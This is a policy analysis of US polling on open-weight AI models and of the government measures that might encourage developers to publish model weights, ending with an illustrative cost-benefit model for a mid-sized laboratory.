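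A July 2024 poll tested one of the political right's arguments for openness, that it protects free speech. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people were asked to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Only 31 percent, apparently of Trump's voters, agreed with JD Vance that open source was a remedy for political bias in AI. Few people will choose an option labelled "less secure", so the 43-point margin probably understates how much people care about the free speech argument.

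The fairest of these polls came from California in September 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation and opposed the bill. One question had respondents choose between the two main fears about AI. In the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 54 percent of the 1,018 likely voters worried more about bad actors using AI, and 31 percent about the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed-source models. This is reasonable evidence that the danger frame was stronger with Californians at the time, but the poll is two years old and respondents were not choosing whether to allow open release.

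No national American poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked directly whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, not even one sponsored by supporters of openness. *Mehrheit von Befragten befürchten neuen Technologieprotektionismus von USA* (曹, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll on open AI by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in which almost 90 percent of respondents agreed that AI models can develop quickly only through open use. The poll is no guide to American opinion, because its 4,717 respondents were internet users who chose to answer on CGTN's English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms.

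### Speed, safety and trust

Pollsters asked a great many questions about AI in general in 2026, and advocates on both sides can find something in the answers.

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 percent held this view, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. A September poll of voters found only half, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Someone who wants AI to slow down might want to keep models closed, because publishing them helps competitors catch up. But a closed laboratory can also move quickly, and outsiders will know less about what it is doing.

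In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and that 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. The questions did not exempt open models, so most respondents would probably want the strongest ones tested too. The pollsters did not mention that some tests might be much harder for open models to pass than for closed ones, and support could fall if people knew a test would effectively ban open models.

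Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse by people is the danger that open weights raise most directly, but closed models can also help criminals, and the question did not distinguish between open and closed models.

The polls on China are just as hard to apply to open AI. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who wants America to lead might want American companies to publish models so that the world builds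 on them, as the 2025 Action Plan argued, or might want those companies to keep their best work away from China.

Many Americans distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Verasight's, 43 percent thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A year earlier, 59 percent of voters told the Napolitan News Service (2025) that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it.

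These figures don't show whether people support openness, because people who give a pollster the same answer about trust may disagree about releasing models. Some who distrust AI companies may favor published weights because they take some power away from those companies, while others may want tighter limits on release because they don't trust a company to judge what is safe to publish.

Many Americans also distrust the administration that would likely control access to AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, found that 55 percent had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Yet when Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49 percent chose the government and 16 percent the companies. People who trust neither may prefer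 the government because they can vote officials out.

### How much the wording matters

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the results of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent across the survey's eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI.

The highest figure came from a choice between required safeguards and no regulation, which would leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity. Only 8 percent chose no regulation. The lowest came from a question about government testing for national security risks, which included critics' fear of "too much influence over private technology companies". Respondents chose required review over voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and a review process likened to the one for new drugs over light-touch oversight by 68 to 20 percent.

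Oversight won on all eight questions, so the direction of opinion is fairly clear, but the AI Policy Institute writes that the size of the majority "depends on the question". The questions described somewhat different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range. Two questions about data centres in the same survey show the effect of framing more clearly, because both worded the proposed ban identically. Fifty-seven percent supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards.

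Small changes in a question's wording can also make public opinion appear to have changed. In January 2025, 52 percent of respondents ranked "keeping powerful AI models out of the hands of America's enemies" above developers' freedom to innovate, while 27 percent preferred the latter. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the result was 71 to 17. Voters may have become more worried, but the institute had also changed "models" to "technology" and added "maintaining America's strategic advantage," a goal few Americans would oppose, to the first option.

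The polls on SB 1047 are the most striking example, because all of them asked Californians about the same bill within about two months.

| Poll | Who wrote the question | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AI Policy Institute | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 2024 | Bold Decision, a polling firm | A new state agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
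| September 2024 | AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball | Safety rules and audits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The July figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The August figures come from Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which told respondents that the law would require small startups "to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines". The question did not mention safety tests or any catastrophe the bill was meant to prevent. Denise Davis, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. But the bill's $100 million threshold excluded nearly all small startups.

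In both of the institute's polls, respondents read that the bill might hurt open-source developers. Respondents in September also read that open-source AI could be essential for competition, innovation and safety research, and a clear majority still supported the bill. That result is harder to dismiss than July's because an opponent of the bill helped write the question.

A survey's sponsor can also choose which part of a policy to emphasise. TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, found that 69 percent of voters thought a single national standard for AI was important so that startups could compete with bigger companies. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating AI. A single national standard generally requires stopping states from setting their own, but TechNet emphasised the benefit to startups, while the institute emphasised the restriction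 on states.

Framing AI as a race with China has a less consistent effect. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Fox did not tell respondents that being careful might mean losing the race. A September 2026 Politico poll did mention this risk, and respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The wording may explain the difference, but Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* mentioned the same risk in April and still found a majority for stricter rules.

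The closest thing to a test of this frame is a May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters by America's New Majority Project (2024), which worked with Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360. The pollsters asked whether policy should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or put limits on it. At first, 66 percent preferred limits. When the pollsters raised the prospect of China taking the lead, preference for speed rose 15 percent among the conservative-leaning group that the project studies. The project acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

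### Opinions formed on the spot

People usually try to answer a pollster's question even if they have never thought about the subject. They combine what the question tells them with their general feelings about technology or government, and pick the closest answer. They may pick a different one a week later, or if the question is introduced differently. Pollsters can't easily tell these answers from settled opinions, because a poll counts both the same way.

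This is very likely to happen with open models. To have a real opinion, a person needs to know that a model consists of weights, that publishing them is different from offering a free app, and that nobody can recall them once they are published. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute assumed that most respondents didn't know that a model consists of weights.

Many people admit they don't know when a pollster makes it easy. Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if an Anthropic model was safe, and let them answer that they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Fifty-six percent chose that answer, 30 percent chose the government, and 14 percent chose Anthropic. Without the extra option, journalists could have reported that Americans trusted the government over Anthropic by two to one.

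The July 2024 poll on SB 1047 shows something similar. After reading the arguments, 59 percent supported the bill. Later in the same survey, only 47 percent said their own representatives should vote for it, and 38 percent weren't sure. Some supporters evidently liked the bill as the question described it but weren't confident enough to tell a legislator how to vote.

Learning more about AI might not make people more supportive of open release. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which favours regulation, found that adults who knew more about AI's current abilities were more likely to support strong rules. But people who claimed expertise, used AI often or worked in the industry were more open to company involvement, as were those who knew little. The finding is a correlation and isn't specific to open models, so the effect of explaining open weights to people is unknown.

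### An experiment on framing

A survey experiment could measure how much framing changes support for open release. Researchers would give all participants the same short description of an open-weight model, check that they understood it, and randomly assign them to one of seven groups. Six groups would each read one additional message, and the control group would read none.

| Group | Additional message |
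|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Science | Researchers and small companies can study the model, check it and build on it |
| Danger | Criminals can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Power | Without open models, a few companies decide who can use AI and at what price |
| China, for release | If American companies don't publish, the world will build on Chinese models |
| China, against release | China's companies and army can download American models too |
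| Both sides | The science and danger messages together, in random order |

The messages should be equally long and about equally persuasive, but persuasiveness is difficult for researchers to judge on their own. They could use the method of CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Before its surveys on public policy, experts from each side check that the briefings are accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available.

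The main question would be "Should American companies be allowed to publish their most capable AI models, so that anyone can download, run and change them?" Respondents could answer "yes", "yes, but only after the model passes an independent safety test", "no", or "I don't know enough to say". The second answer would let researchers distinguish people who want a test from people who want a ban. Respondents would then be asked whether publishing such a model would improve or worsen their opinion of the company.

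The sample would need to be large. If about half of people choose a given answer, comparing two groups of n people each gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 × √(0.5/n), or roughly 6 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people split into seven equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. The researchers should also announce their main comparisons in advance, because with seven groups some differences will appear by chance.

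If the danger message cut support for release by 15 points and the science message raised it by only 3, politicians who warn about open models would have an advantage over those who praise them. If each message had a large effect alone but the two cancelled out in the group that read both, framing would matter less in a real debate, where people hear both sides. If the two China messages had opposite effects, politicians could use competition with China to either raise or lower support for openness.

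If all the groups differed only slightly, the explanation would depend on how many people said they didn't know enough. If few did, people probably held settled views that one message couldn't change. If half of every group did, most of the public would have no view for a message to change.

The researchers should repeat the main question two weeks later without showing any message. If the effect has disappeared by then, that would suggest people had formed an opinion on the spot, though a real campaign repeats its message many times, so its effect might last longer. The researchers should also ask at the start how much people trust AI companies, to see whether distrustful people favour open release after the power message and restrictions after the danger message. Existing polls cannot show this.

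### Whether the numbers reach politicians and companies

Advocates act as if politicians read polls. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were promoting a bill that would stop states from regulating AI development. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide opposition in surveys of their districts. Earlier that year, the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reported that 81 percent of voters in toss-up House districts supported regulatory safeguards.

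Politicians who changed position because of such a poll are much harder to find. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about two weeks after the September 2024 survey found 62 percent of likely voters in favour. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". When people want AI to be safe but have no strong views on how, a politician can reject a particular bill and still say that he shares their goal.

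Federal policy has not followed the polls closely either. About a week after President Trump signed his June order on voluntary early access, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required review by nearly three to one, but the August testing framework was still voluntary.

One reason may be that AI has seldom decided how people vote. In the institute's July 2024 survey, 47 percent of Californians said that a state legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. AI had become more prominent by the 2026 election. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. That is weak evidence that AI won them any seats, since voters had many other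 reasons to choose a party. It is even weaker evidence of what voters think about open models, because even if politicians can gain from promising regulation, an election doesn't show what that regulation should do about published weights.

Voters are more likely to punish politicians over data centres than over open weights. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. People can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bill. Publishing a model has no comparable effect on a particular district, so a member of Congress can probably take either side on open weights without hearing much from constituents.

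Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang did not cite polls as a reason for their release decisions. Companies have good reason to focus more on what people use than on what they tell pollsters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* points out that Americans made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores in early 2025, despite caring about America's lead over China. Those downloads don't show support for open models either, because the app ran on DeepSeek's own servers, and most people who installed it probably wanted a good free chatbot and had no reason to care whether its weights were public.

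## What government support for open AI would look like

A government that wants more open models can praise them, or it can change what developers gain or lose by publishing them. One test of practical support is whether any developer will pay less, earn more or face less legal risk because of it.

Much of the apparent government support for open AI in 2026 consisted of requests for someone else to act. In August, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked the administration to devise incentives for open-weight models, leaving officials to choose them (Sen. Jim Banks, *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate*, 2026). In September, the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, asked for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" (Open Source Initiative, *We Must Open the Frontier*, 2026). On December 2, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve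 access to open models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

Under the decision rule described earlier, a developer that hears steady official praise may expect less blame and fewer new rules. But praise doesn't replace the revenue a developer loses by releasing a model openly, and that loss is the main reason the strongest models stay closed.

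The July 24 letter hosted by Microsoft was more specific. Its signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, but did not say how much public money they wanted. They also opposed premature restrictions on open models and sweeping restrictions on distillation.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee passed on September 1, would do a little more than praise open models. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, develop policies to help, and publish comparisons with models from adversary countries. Evans's summary mentions no grants, tax credits or purchases. A favourable comparison could win an American developer some customers, but an accurate one might show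 that the Chinese model is better and cheaper.

### Computing power and research money

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024 following an order by President Biden, and the pilot has outlasted the order. On April 29, 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent (ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to committee that day.

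Small businesses and nonprofits could also apply under the bill, according to the policy-analysis service PRIA. The office running NAIRR could offer a free tier, so a startup might train or test a small model cheaply. The office would also encourage open-source software, which is much weaker than requiring startups to publish what they build with public help.

NAIRR's main weakness is that it spreads its computing power over many projects. Nathan Lambert argued in *Towards American Truly Open Models* (Interconnects, August 2025) that such programmes broaden research but can't produce a leading model, which needs thousands of chips in one place.

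A related service at Argonne National Laboratory runs open-weight and specialised scientific models for researchers (Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026)). It makes open models more useful to scientists but brings little money to developers who already give their weights away.

The federal government also funds fully open models directly. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia awarded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that develops OLMo, $152 million, according to Ai2's *NSF Mid-Scale RI-2*. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in funding and infrastructure over five years, and Ai2 will publish the training data along with the weights (Jon Peddie Research's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*).

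The award comes to about $30 million a year, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. It can fund models that scientists can study completely, but probably not ones that compete with Kimi. It also doesn't change what Ai2 releases, because Ai2 already published everything. Public funding like this improves open models but doesn't persuade any company to open a closed one.

Lambert's ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project is a campaign for much more concentrated spending. Lambert wrote that he was not raising money or starting an organisation. He originally wanted the United States to maintain at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips for training open models, but the project later changed this to multiple laboratories.

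Lambert argued in 2025 that Meta was competing almost alone against at least five Chinese laboratories. The share of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face built on Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly half to 15 percent in under a year, while the share built on Alibaba's Qwen had passed 40 percent. Companies, philanthropies or federal agencies could supply a laboratory with chips on condition that it published its models. Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 chips would cost at least $100 million, Slashdot reports. That is more than the entire Ai2 award provides in three years.

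The estimate is probably too low now, because Lambert had in mind models of roughly 200 to 600 billion weights and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A public laboratory would also have to keep buying chips to stay near the front. Meta and Amazon have published stronger American models without such a programme. The best remaining argument for ATOM is that companies usually don't publish their training data, training code or intermediate versions, all of which Lambert wanted released. His proposal also needs a rule for what the laboratory should do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

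### Shared data and public testing

If the government pays once for good training data and tests, every developer that uses them saves money. The Energy Department is trying a version of this. On August 7, 2026, it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The startup Arcee AI is leading development of the first one, Genesis-Science-1, with help from scientists at the national laboratories (Arcee AI, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026).

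Universities, companies and laboratories can offer scientific texts, code, worked examples and tests. Before making a final selection, reviewers check whether each contribution suits the project, who holds the rights, whether experts are available to support it, and whether it will work technically. Contributors receive early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report.

The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, a wider programme to speed up science with AI. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects under that mission, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The department gave no funding figure for the open-model initiative at its launch.

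The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lets contributors to the initiative specify how others may handle their material, so the public will get a model but not necessarily the data behind it. Another developer may have to collect the same data again. The first application deadline was only a week after the launch, which favoured organisations that already had material ready.

Government testing would help small developers more directly. A developer would give government testers its weights before publication, and the testers would evaluate the model with and without its safeguards. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has already evaluated Chinese open models, so it has some of the necessary tools and staff.

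In June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan and colleagues circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary standards on subjects including model tampering (Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It would also create shared test facilities involving national laboratories and private companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Congress could require CAISI to spend part of its budget on free tests for small developers.

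According to FedScoop, the same draft offers grants to people who maintain widely used open-source software. The grants are for finding and fixing flaws in ordinary code, not for supporting open models.

A small developer might refuse even a free government test. A developer that publishes a model despite alarming test results will look reckless after an attack. Customers could also come to distrust untested models, gradually turning a voluntary service into a requirement. Supporters of mandatory testing would welcome that change, but developers who had to wait months for a test would not.

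### An antitrust safe harbor in exchange for open models

Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and AI laboratories are unsure how far it lets them work together on security. In-house lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, according to Just Security, and legal review may be even harder for small startups. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw regulators' attention.

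The leading laboratories want Congress to give them a safe harbor that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute proposed that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models in return. The laboratory would release them on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

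Advocates of a regular release schedule think it matters because American companies release open models irregularly. A startup choosing a model to build on can't tell whether there will be another version next year, so it may start with Qwen or DeepSeek. Meta's refusal to say whether it would publish Muse Spark 1.3 or Muse Wonder creates the kind of uncertainty they want to remove.

The proposal is attractive because it would cost taxpayers little and is aimed at the companies with the best closed models. But those companies also have the most revenue to lose, and the protection may be worth less to them than that revenue. Congress might also grant part of the protection without conditions. The June draft would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American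 Artificial Intelligence Act*. If laboratories can get most of the protection they want without conditions, they have little reason to publish anything.

Lawfare's examples of possible cooperation between AI companies include pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. A joint pause might prevent a disaster, but under broad antitrust protection it could also let the market leaders stop competing for a while. Congress would need to list what companies may discuss and exclude prices and customers.

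The law would also have to specify what happens when a model fails its evaluation. A laboratory that kept its protection could submit models it expected to fail and never publish anything, but the threat of losing protection would give it a strong reason to pressure the evaluator. One answer would be to require the laboratory to publish a weaker or filtered version within a fixed period.

*Position* (2025) argues that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models, which researchers could study while the main products stayed closed. Laboratories would lose much less revenue than if they published a strong model, but some dangerous abilities may appear only in the larger models.

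### Protection for researchers and exemptions for weaker models

An AI company's terms of service may forbid people from trying to get around a model's safeguards. Outside safety researchers need to do this, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued for it. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as hacking, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

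A safe harbor would protect researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it. It matters most for closed models, because researchers can test downloaded weights without an account, but it could also help with open models whose licences restrict use. However, an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Congress could limit protection to noncommercial science, but that would exclude security companies, which do much of this work.

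Developers might not welcome the immediate effect, since outsiders would publicise more flaws. But a developer could learn about a flaw in a hosted model before releasing the weights.

Exemptions for less capable models would reduce small developers' legal costs. The June draft distinguishes "frontier developers" from "large frontier developers", so lawmakers could impose heavier duties on the larger companies. An exemption for every open model would also cover the most capable ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

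That seems right for equally capable models, though developers of open models cannot carry out some duties, such as monitoring users. Brookings warns that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in the field to other countries. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by requiring a result, such as a low risk of serious misuse, rather than controls that only a hosted service can operate.

### Government as a customer

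A federal agency can download an open model for free, so it pays instead for computers to run the model, adaptation to the agency's needs, and technical support. In May 2026 the Energy Department chose Reflection AI as the model provider for its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). A contract like that brings the developer revenue and may reassure other customers.

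An agency that wants to use an open model could hire a company other than the developer to run it. A general government preference for open models would then help cloud companies more than the developer that paid for the training. To make publishing more attractive, the government would have to buy services from the developer itself, or the developer would need a licence that gave it a share of hosting revenue.

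Republican Senator Tom Cotton wants to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models and to "actively nurture" American open AI (Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). A ban would remove some competition for American open models, but many agencies and contractors might buy closed American models instead.

Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, a public promise to pay for something that nobody has made yet. The government would set objective criteria for performance and safety, then pay a fixed sum to American developers that delivered open-weight models meeting them. It would pay nothing for failures and take no ownership of the companies. Investors could lend against the expected payment, which would help some open-weight laboratories that have had trouble raising money.

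Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be tens of billions of dollars. Even $10 billion is a hundred times Lambert's minimum estimate for 10,000 chips. The criteria would be hard to write, because a score that looks ambitious when Congress approves the money could be ordinary a year later. If officials set the standard too low, they would pay companies such as Meta and Amazon for models those companies planned to publish anyway.

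### Conditions on release

Supporters of tiered release would decide how openly to release a model based on the risks found in testing. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. For a riskier model, the developer could give access to vetted researchers or keep the model on its own servers.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026, describes how a developer might do this. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

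| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers the model only as a hosted service while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Suspends release until it has evaluated the model again |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous this year could therefore become acceptable later if hospitals had better security or DNA suppliers screened their orders.

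The developer should assess retrained versions because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for everyone else to use. If the model's training, design or tools change significantly, the developer should run new tests on whatever the change affects.

The framework is voluntary and leaves a lot to judgment. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four considerations, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. A company that needs attention or revenue from a release would also be choosing the zone for its own model. An official version would need independent evaluators and a published explanation for each decision.

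Some American developers already favour staged release. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines describes a path from a monitored API to full publication, in which access widens only when the evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can use the early stages to watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. But the LLaMA leak showed that the intermediate stages have to be secure.

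### What each instrument changes for the developer

| Instrument | Revenue or costs | Blame for misuse | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Cheaper computing | No direct effect | Little effect |
| Ai2 award | Pays for fully open models | Little effect | Terms of the grant |
| ATOM laboratory | Would pay for large-scale training | Some might shift to funders | Duty to publish |
| Shared data and tools | Lower development costs | Less, if they improve safety | Fewer disputes if rights are clear |
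| Free public testing | Lower testing costs | Less after a good result, more after a bad one | Evidence of reasonable care |
| Manhattan Institute trade | Loses some sales of closed models | Depends on the evaluation | Antitrust protection |
| Researcher safe harbor | Cost of handling more reports | More at first, perhaps less later | Gives up some claims against researchers |
| Exemption for weaker models | Lower compliance costs | Little effect | Fewer duties |
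| Government contracts | New revenue, if the developer wins them | Some reassurance for other customers | Purchasing rules |
| Advance market commitment | Large payment on delivery | Less if the safety criteria are credible | Must meet the criteria |
| Tiered release | Delayed or reduced benefits from publishing | Less if the tests are credible | Possible limits on release |

Only a few of these forms of support could replace a substantial amount of lost revenue. Several would make it cheaper to build a model without giving the developer any more reason to publish it.

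### A mid-sized laboratory decides

Suppose an American laboratory has finished a model about six months behind the best closed ones. It sells access to the model and is considering whether to publish the weights. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

Publishing the model would bring the laboratory 40 in wider adoption, outside improvements and easier hiring, after spending 3 on extra safety tests, but would lose it 55 in revenue. The laboratory also estimates a 5 percent chance of blame that would cost 200 and a 20 percent chance of new rules that would cost 50 to follow, an expected cost of 10 each. The expected result is 40 − 55 − 10 − 10 = −35, so the laboratory keeps the model closed.

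| What the government does | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −35 |
| Praises open models, halving the expected chance of costly rules | +5 | −30 |
| Gives computing time worth 10, whether or not the laboratory publishes | 0 | −35 |
| Offers antitrust protection worth 5 in exchange for publishing | +5 | −30 |
| Tests the model for free; a good result cuts the chance of blame to 3 percent | +7 | −28 |
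| Exempts models of this ability, cutting the chance of costly rules to 5 percent | +7.5 | −27.5 |
| Offers a contract worth 25 in profit if the laboratory publishes | +25 | −10 |
| Combines the test, exemption and contract | +39.5 | +4.5 |
| Pays 50 on publication | +50 | +15 |

Free computing time does not affect whether the laboratory publishes its model, because the laboratory keeps the time either way. It might still have determined whether the laboratory trained the model at all. A government that wants its money to affect publication has to make it conditional on publication.

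None of the smaller measures changes the decision alone, but the contract, test and exemption together do. They would not be enough for a leading laboratory. If publishing cost it 2,000 in revenue and everything else stayed the same, it would need a payment of nearly 2,000.

Suppose the test shows that a retrained copy could help with a serious attack, and the mid-sized laboratory raises its estimate of the chance of blame to 30 percent. Its expected cost of blame rises to 60, but a payment of 100 with no safety condition would still make publishing worth +15. A large subsidy for open models therefore needs a safety test, though a modest subsidy might do little harm without one.

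### Where supporters of openness and testing agree

Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and the July letter's signatories want help for startups and researchers. Both should therefore accept public computing power and fully open scientific models, at least well below the frontier. They would probably also accept exemptions for less capable models, since Amodei proposed one and small developers would benefit.

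Publicly funded evaluation is a less obvious area of agreement. The letter's signatories asked for investment in evaluation frameworks, and Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. Free tests would address the complaint that safety rules favour rich companies, and would give supporters of testing the evidence they want. Legal protection for good-faith researchers would serve a similar purpose, although companies on both sides might dislike giving up the right to sue them.

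The two sides disagree about what should happen after a bad result. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while supporters of mandatory testing want officials to be able to act before any harm occurs. If a laboratory experiment showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, one side might consider that a demonstrated harm and the other a hypothetical one.

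They also disagree about government support for frontier open models. Lambert wants American open models to be among the best in the world. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but acknowledges that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. A supporter of testing could conclude from this that the government should fund open models only after closed models of similar ability have been in use for some months.

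Under the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade, supporters of openness would get regular releases but would have to accept an independent evaluator with the power to delay one. Supporters of testing would get that evaluator but would have to accept strong open models that passed. Congress would have to define a passing result before either side could judge the bargain.
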